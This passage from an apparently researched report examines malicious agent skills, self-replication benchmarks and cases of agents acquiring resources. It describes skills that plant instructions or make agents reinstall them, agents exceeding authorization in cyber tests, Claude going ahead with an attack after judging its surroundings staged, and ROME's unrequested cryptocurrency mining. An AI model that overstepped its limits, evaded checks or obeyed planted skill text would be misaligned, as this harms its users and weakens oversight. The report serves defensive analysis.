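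A scan also covers only what an entry contains when it is scanned. In June 2026, the security company AIR created a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a link. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. AIR then changed what was behind the link. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review on GitHub, which confirms part of the story.

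Zenity recommends running each skill with a live agent and watching what it does. This method caught the Paperclip look-alikes, whose visible text contained only a download command. An attacker can still delay the harmful behavior. The server Fogel described would have looked harmless in any test that stopped after two tool calls.

Checking publishers could help against large campaigns. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that a Chinese security company, Antiy, traced at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Limiting how much a new account can publish would have made that campaign slower and more expensive. Identity checks like those in the official MCP Registry would stop a stranger from publishing under Postmark's domain, but they wouldn't have stopped the Paperclip attacker, who controlled the look-alike account and its domain.

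Waiting periods are another option. ClawHub's one-week minimum age for accounts was too short to deter anyone who planned ahead. Some package managers, the programs that install code from sites like npm, have started to ignore new versions for 24 to 72 hours. This helps only if someone finds the problem during the wait. Koi reported postmark-mcp eight days after the harmful version came out, so a three-day delay would have reduced the damage without preventing it.

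### Comparison with npm and PyPI

Most of these attacks follow methods that criminals had used for years on npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI. They imitate a trusted name, start with a clean version, or run code during installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package from June that copied the name of a well-known MCP server for databases. Installing it sent the computer's name to an outside server before any agent had read a tool description. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they came from a few large campaigns and mostly did familiar things, such as stealing credentials.

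Attackers can still reach far more users through older sites such as npm. In September 2025, the same month as postmark-mcp, one phishing email let an attacker take over more than 18 npm packages with nearly 2 billion downloads, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. The packages were genuine, so checking the publisher's identity wouldn't have protected their users.

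But npm and PyPI also have more people and automated systems looking for malware. The Paperclip attacker uploaded two packages to PyPI in July, and outsiders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The same attacker's skills went unnoticed for about three weeks. This comparison covers only one attacker, and it is somewhat unfair because the packages contained the malicious code while the skills only linked to it. Both packages also continued to record downloads until July 26, despite the early detection.

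The main difference is that a package's description has no effect unless a person acts on it, and a strange command may make that person suspicious. An agent may run the command as part of its task. The attacker also doesn't need to put malicious code in the entry, because a sentence in ordinary English can send the agent to fetch it. Antivirus programs look for known code, so they may miss such a sentence.

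Text can also change what the agent does after the task is over. Zenity found a skill that directed the agent to edit its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. One skill in *MalSkillBench*'s collection described the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" that expands and evolves, and included a script to rewrite the agent's instructions accordingly. Uninstalling such a skill may not undo these changes, so the user would also need to check the agent's instructions.

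### How common the problem is

Estimates of the share of malicious skills differ by a factor of more than 100:

| Count | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, all of ClawHub, early February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 12% |
| Koi, ClawHub, February 16 | 824 of more than 10,700 | Under 8% |
| Bitdefender, OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the first weeks | Not given | About 17% |
| Cisco, ClawHub, March | More than 800 | About 20% |
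| Skills from several public registries, confirmed by their behavior | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

Unit 42 reports the Bitdefender figure, and *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, reports the last two figures. Cisco's 20% would imply a catalog of about 4,000 skills, but Koi had already counted more than 10,700 in February, so Cisco probably used an outdated total. The lowest figure comes from a much larger set of skills and a stricter test, which would miss any skill that did nothing malicious while researchers were observing it.

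These shares don't measure a user's chance of getting a malicious skill, because one campaign can fill a catalog with near-copies that almost nobody installs, while a single popular skill can reach many people. Counts also depend on when someone checked the catalog. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a new total in November, which may include skills from the earlier campaigns.

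The known cases are those that a scanner flagged or a researcher happened to examine, so the total is unknown, and crude attacks and large campaigns are probably overrepresented. A skill that subtly steers users to a worse service might never be noticed.

Most of those who found the malicious listings also sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in making the danger seem large. They include Koi, Snyk, Zenity and Palo Alto Networks, which now offers Koi's software as its own. Snyk (2026) put "1467 malicious payloads" in the headline of its February audit, while *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report on the company's scans, describes 76 skills that researchers had confirmed by hand. The 76 include republished copies of the same skill, and the researchers hadn't had time to check everything their scanner flagged. The individual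 cases are more reliable than the totals, because outsiders can often check them against public code and removal records.

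## Tests and incidents in which agents acquired resources

Even without a malicious listing, an agent can acquire things its user never asked for, for example by overestimating what a job requires and buying far too much from an honest company. Catalogs could make this more common because they let a program find a service, sign up and pay by running commands. But agents were already acquiring resources without catalogs, and a catalog's operator may be able to stop a purchase that nobody else would notice in time.

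### Whether catalogs widen what agents acquire

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on holding AI agents accountable, points out that money and energy help with nearly every goal and that an AI can't run without computing power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger claim, known as instrumental convergence, that an agent sufficiently directed at a goal will tend to gather resources and resist interference because both are useful for almost any goal.

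An agent can overspend without any such tendency. It only has to conclude that another server would help and be able to get one. Until recently agents usually couldn't, because a person had to open the account and enter the card details. Cloudflare presents its protocol with Stripe as a way to "remove many steps that might otherwise require a human in the loop". Those steps were tedious, but the person doing them knew that the agent was about to acquire something. A developer who has to open an account with an email service by hand will probably consider whether the website needs the service.

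The main objection is that agents can already find suppliers without a catalog. Coding agents regularly did so in the studies of vendor choice. A model that needs computing power has information about Amazon's cloud service from its training data, and some agents can operate a browser. If that is enough, a catalog mostly changes which supplier an agent uses. It would still add small and new suppliers that are missing from the training data, but an agent can waste just as much money at a well-known company.

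Defenders of catalogs can also argue that a purchase through a catalog is easier to refuse. An agent using Stripe Projects buys in the name of a signed-in user, under a monthly limit, through a company that can decline the order. Arbel and colleagues consider a link between each AI action and an identifiable human essential for accountability, and compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities. This argument is weaker for x402, where the seller doesn't need to know who funded the wallet. It also assumes that an agent refused by the catalog can't buy elsewhere.

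Much of the disagreement comes down to which obstacle was holding agents back. The protocols remove different ones:

| Step | Obstacle for an agent on its own | What removes it | What can still stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | It doesn't know that a suitable service exists | ARD registries, Stripe's catalog, the x402 catalogs | The registry may leave the service out |
| Selection | Prices and features are spread over many websites | Catalog entries in a common format | A company's approved list |
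| Getting credentials | Sign-up forms and identity checks | Stripe vouches for the user; x402 needs no account | The user's refusal to link an existing account |
| Payment | It has no means of paying | Stripe's payment token; an x402 wallet | A monthly limit; an empty wallet |
| Use | Each service works differently | MCP and A2A | Controls on the agent's outside connections |

Stripe Projects and x402 probably matter more for unplanned acquisition than ARD does, because they cover the two steps where a person used to get involved. An agent that already has an unrestricted credential for a large cloud provider faces none of these obstacles there, with or without a catalog.

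### Tests of getting money and computing power

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a benchmark called RepliBench for the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. Such a model would have to obtain money and computers, so the benchmark tests some of the skills an agent would need to buy services. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). In some tasks, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass the "know your customer" checks that financial companies use to verify customers' identities.

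AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy on the new computer and keep their access to it. AISI reports scores by stage, so a good result for obtaining money and computing power could still include failures at the identity checks.

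The RepliBench tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and AISI warns that a model that passes them may fail in a real setting. A model copying itself on the real internet would also have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that RepliBench scores the steps separately and never tests them as one sequence.

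How much a catalog would add depends on what the agent must do after acquiring the resource. Suppose a model obtains computing power in 80% of its attempts and then gets a lasting copy running in 10% of those cases. (Both numbers are invented.) The whole sequence succeeds 8% of the time. A catalog that made the purchase certain would raise this only to 10%, because the later stages would still fail 90% of the time. An ordinary unplanned purchase has no later stages, so for a user who doesn't want the agent to buy anything, the catalog would raise the chance of an unwanted purchase from 80% to 100%.

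None of the models in AISI's 2025 results had access to ARD or Stripe Projects, which appeared in 2026. The benchmark also measures what models can do when asked, so it gives little evidence of how often they would buy something without being asked.

The later stages have become easier since then. Air and colleagues had agents set up a working copy of an open-weight model on another test machine. Their success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The agents were explicitly told to do this, and they took over a poorly protected machine. They didn't have to pay for it or prove their identity, so the experiment doesn't show whether identity checks still stop agents. It also didn't involve a service catalog.

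In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated the support for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies they reviewed pointed in opposite directions. Their review covers systems up to mid-2025, so the rating is best read as a judgment on older models. They also think the evidence can improve only so much, because researchers can't responsibly release a model onto the real internet to see whether it spreads, and without such a test nobody can be sure that laboratory results carry over.

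Developers have also given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer lists it as a trigger for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. Both companies may still test for it, but they have less reason to publish regular results.

### The DN42 bill

In the best-documented incident, an agent bought too much computing power from a provider that its operator had chosen. DN42 is a network where hobbyists practice running the kind of technology that connects the internet. On May 9, 2026, the agent asked the network's administrators to register it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request, in which the agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline of the following week, when its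 key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, would expire.

The agent added that its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories, and asked an administrator to do the registration for it. Members told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission.

The agent was much less restrained with the AWS key. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent decided it needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, and other equipment to spread the load. The servers' combined capacity was 112.5 gigabits per second, more than five times the 20 gigabits at which the agent planned to scan. It then ran its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole system. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30.

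DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title is probably a joke, since AWS later cut the bill to $1,894 and the post is filed under "Fun".

The operator asked for a scan and supplied the key, so they presumably expected to pay for a server. They probably did not expect five large ones, which resulted from a bad estimate of the work. The duplicates served no purpose. Nothing in either account suggests that the agent sought computing power for anything except the scan.

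One DN42 member doubted at the time that an agent had written the request and suspected a scam. Lan Tian's post also has sections on misleading the agent and wasting its outgoing traffic. AWS normally charges for outgoing traffic, so members may have increased the bill.

No service catalog was involved. The operator had picked AWS, opened the account and provided the means of payment before the agent started. This is good evidence that agents can overspend without a catalog, since a single unrestricted credential was enough.

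A catalog's controls might have helped in this case. Stripe's default limit of $100 per provider is far below the final charge. But a limit on charges works poorly if the provider adds up costs after a delay. InfoQ explains that AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours old, and that its budget alerts use the same data. AWS records the start of a new server within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on those records, along with rules that prevent an agent's account from starting expensive types of server.

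A catalog operator that handles each request for a new service can apply such a rule before the service starts. But once an agent has a provider's API token, it may be able to order more from the provider directly, and the operator might see only the resulting charges. For example, an agent could pass a sensible check on one small server and then start four large ones.

Purchases may also help outsiders detect agents that have escaped control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists, suggests looking for unusual bills and patterns in how agents obtain computing power. Investigators would need help from cloud and payment companies, which hold most of this information. The methods haven't been tested on real cases. An unusual bill also wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, because the DN42 agent's purchases might have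 looked much like those of an agent trying to copy itself.

### What is known about ROME

The ROME case would be more worrying than DN42 if its strongest version were true. SC Media's *The ROME Incident*, a commentary by Shira Shamban of the security company CYE, describes ROME as an experimental model that an Alibaba research team built for software engineering. Shamban writes that during training, Alibaba's security monitors found that the model had started mining cryptocurrency and opened hidden connections to outside computers without being asked to do either.

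Shamban goes further and writes that the agent had decided it needed more computing power and capital, and that it paid for services from company accounts and digital wallets. The column gives no source for these claims. If true, they would make ROME a clear case of an agent seeking resources for its own ends, so they need better evidence.

The mining by itself could have a more ordinary explanation. ROME was being trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and a reward encourages those that work. A model that can run any command may run a strange one by chance, especially if the training doesn't penalize it. It also isn't obvious how mined coins would have raised the model's score on software tasks. Intruders commonly use hijacked cloud accounts for mining, so investigators would have to rule out a break-in. Shamban says the activity came from inside the system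 and not through a leaked credential, which is evidence against a break-in but doesn't establish why the model did it.

The commentary doesn't mention a service catalog. The mining used processors that Alibaba already had, so the model didn't need to find a supplier or open an account. A spending limit in a catalog would not have prevented the mining, but a fixed cap on the processors available to the model might have.

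### Resources taken during cyber tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had gone beyond what anyone had authorized during cybersecurity tests. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, classifies all three sets of incidents as unauthorized resource acquisition. The agents gained access to other organizations' computers, used credentials that weren't theirs, opened online accounts and stored working data on public file-sharing services. In AISI's tests, one agent also invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer.

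In one of the Anthropic cases, Claude needed an account on a site for publishing software. The site required an email address, and getting one required a phone number. Claude tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider and completed the registration.

The phone requirement and the lack of money each blocked one route, but Claude still got the account. Free services that require little information may therefore be the weakest point in any system that relies on identity checks. This is only one case, though, and the check was fairly light. An agent would probably find it much harder to open a bank account.

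A funded x402 wallet might have made this easier if a seller in a catalog offered phone numbers without asking for identification. A Stripe account might have made it harder to hide, because each new account would have been linked to a named user. IST describes no service catalog in any of the incidents. But the publishing site is itself a kind of public catalog, and Claude used its new account to add a harmful package, so agents can evidently create bad listings as well as be harmed by them.

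These tests differed from ordinary use. IST lists three conditions the incidents shared: some safety filters were switched off for testing, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. In the Anthropic case, the instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation. Claude wrote in its reasoning that the action would be an attack on the real internet, but then concluded that its surroundings were staged and went ahead.

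IST found that the agents were focused on the assigned exercise and saw no sign that they had a broader goal. That finding fits the DN42 case better than it fits the strongest version of the ROME story. It is only partly reassuring, because a user can lose money or face legal trouble over an agent that is only trying to finish its task. Newer models are not necessarily more restrained. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

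### Agents that hold money on purpose

Some developers want agents to have their own money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its title term as an AI system that can pay for and extend its own operation without a person. Most agents today stop when their operator stops paying for computing power, but an agent that could earn money and spend it on computing power and tools would keep running. The paper calls this a near-term possibility and discusses how developers could build such an agent from existing techniques. That argument is weaker evidence than a working agent with a record of income and expenses.

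Catalogs would be unusually important to such an agent because it would have to replace suppliers that close or raise their prices, perhaps long after anyone last gave it instructions. It could pay suppliers through x402, whereas Stripe Projects would tie it to a user who could cut it off.

Public records show that wallets linked to agents are active, but they don't show much about whether the agents support themselves. Jin and colleagues found 605 wallets linked to a sample of registered agents that offered MCP services. Between January 1 and August 1, 2026, 445 of these wallets sent at least one successful transaction. They sent 87,359 in total, an average of about 196 each.

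Jin and colleagues sorted the transactions into types such as transfers, trades and loans. A payment for a server would look like any other transfer, so the sample can't be used to count how many agents bought their own computing power. Some of the activity may not come from agents, because the researchers used the owner's wallet when they couldn't find a separate one for the agent. The data also doesn't record whether an agent found its suppliers through a catalog.

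Developers of these systems have had trouble controlling spending. Jin and colleagues examined 377 problems reported in public software projects and found that missing security controls were the most common complaint. Where agents could act without proper authorization, projects responded by separating the power to sign payments from the rest of the agent and adding permission or confirmation steps. Some projects meant to let agents transact independently have therefore had to bring back checks much like those that provisioning protocols remove.

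Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure for agents with assets called an "A-corp", a company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. It could make contracts and hold money, and a digital certificate would link each action to the company and so to its owners. Courts could then hold someone responsible, and the company could lose assets if its agents broke the law. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the structure voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require it.

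Unplanned acquisition is also harder to define for an agent like this. If its owner tells it only to stay in business, the owner has in effect asked for whatever computing power that takes, but might still be surprised by a particular purchase.

### An experiment with and without a catalog

The incidents don't show how much catalogs matter, because nobody knows what the same agents would have done if they'd had a catalog. Researchers could find out by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without one.

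The comparison needs some care because products such as Stripe Projects combine a catalog with a way to pay. If an agent with Stripe Projects bought more than an agent with nothing, the payment system could be the whole explanation. Researchers could separate the two with four conditions:

| | No means of payment | Capped account or wallet |
|---|---|---|
| **Browser and command line only** | What agents obtain for free by themselves | What they buy from suppliers they already know or find on the web |
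| **The same, plus a catalog** | Whether the catalog leads to more free accounts | Whether it leads to more purchases |

The difference between the two cells in the right-hand column would be the catalog's effect on agents that can pay. All four conditions would need the same suppliers, with an ordinary sign-up page for agents that don't use the catalog. A fifth condition could use an approved list and have a person confirm each order, to test whether a catalog can reduce unplanned purchases.

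Some tasks should require a purchase, some should not, and some should have an unstated need, such as the email service behind a contact form. A few should forbid spending. People who don't know which condition a run came from could then sort each new account, charge and running service as requested, unforeseen but useful, useless, or forbidden. This would separate a helpful subscription from thirty spare domains, which a single total would count together.

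Researchers would also need to record how many tasks the agents completed, since an agent without a catalog might buy less because it gave up. They should measure cost separately from the number of purchases, because one run like DN42 could cost more than hundreds of small ones.

The experiment would have to be fairly large if unplanned purchases are rare. Suppose agents made an unplanned purchase in 5% of runs without a catalog and 10% of runs with one. Researchers would need about 430 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 1% and 2%, they would need about 2,300 in each.

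Simulated money could distort the results, because an agent that suspects a simulation might spend more freely than it would with a real card. In the Anthropic case, Claude went ahead because it believed its surroundings were staged. A company that runs many agents could avoid this problem by giving a random half of its real sessions access to a catalog, with low spending limits. It would learn more about ordinary behavior, but it would have to tell its customers and accept some unwanted bills.

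None of the tests or incidents described here compares the same agents with and without a catalog. Some existing benchmarks could supply parts of a test that does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists PropensityBench, which uses 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools to measure what models would do if they had dangerous abilities. It also lists a 2026 test by Hopman and colleagues that covers resource acquisition in realistic tasks.

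*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent must keep an AI service running smoothly while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down to reclaim computing power. This puts the agent under pressure to take more resources, and the researchers watch whether it makes additional copies of the service. Adding a catalog of outside computing providers to half of the runs could show whether an agent that runs short looks for more computing power there.
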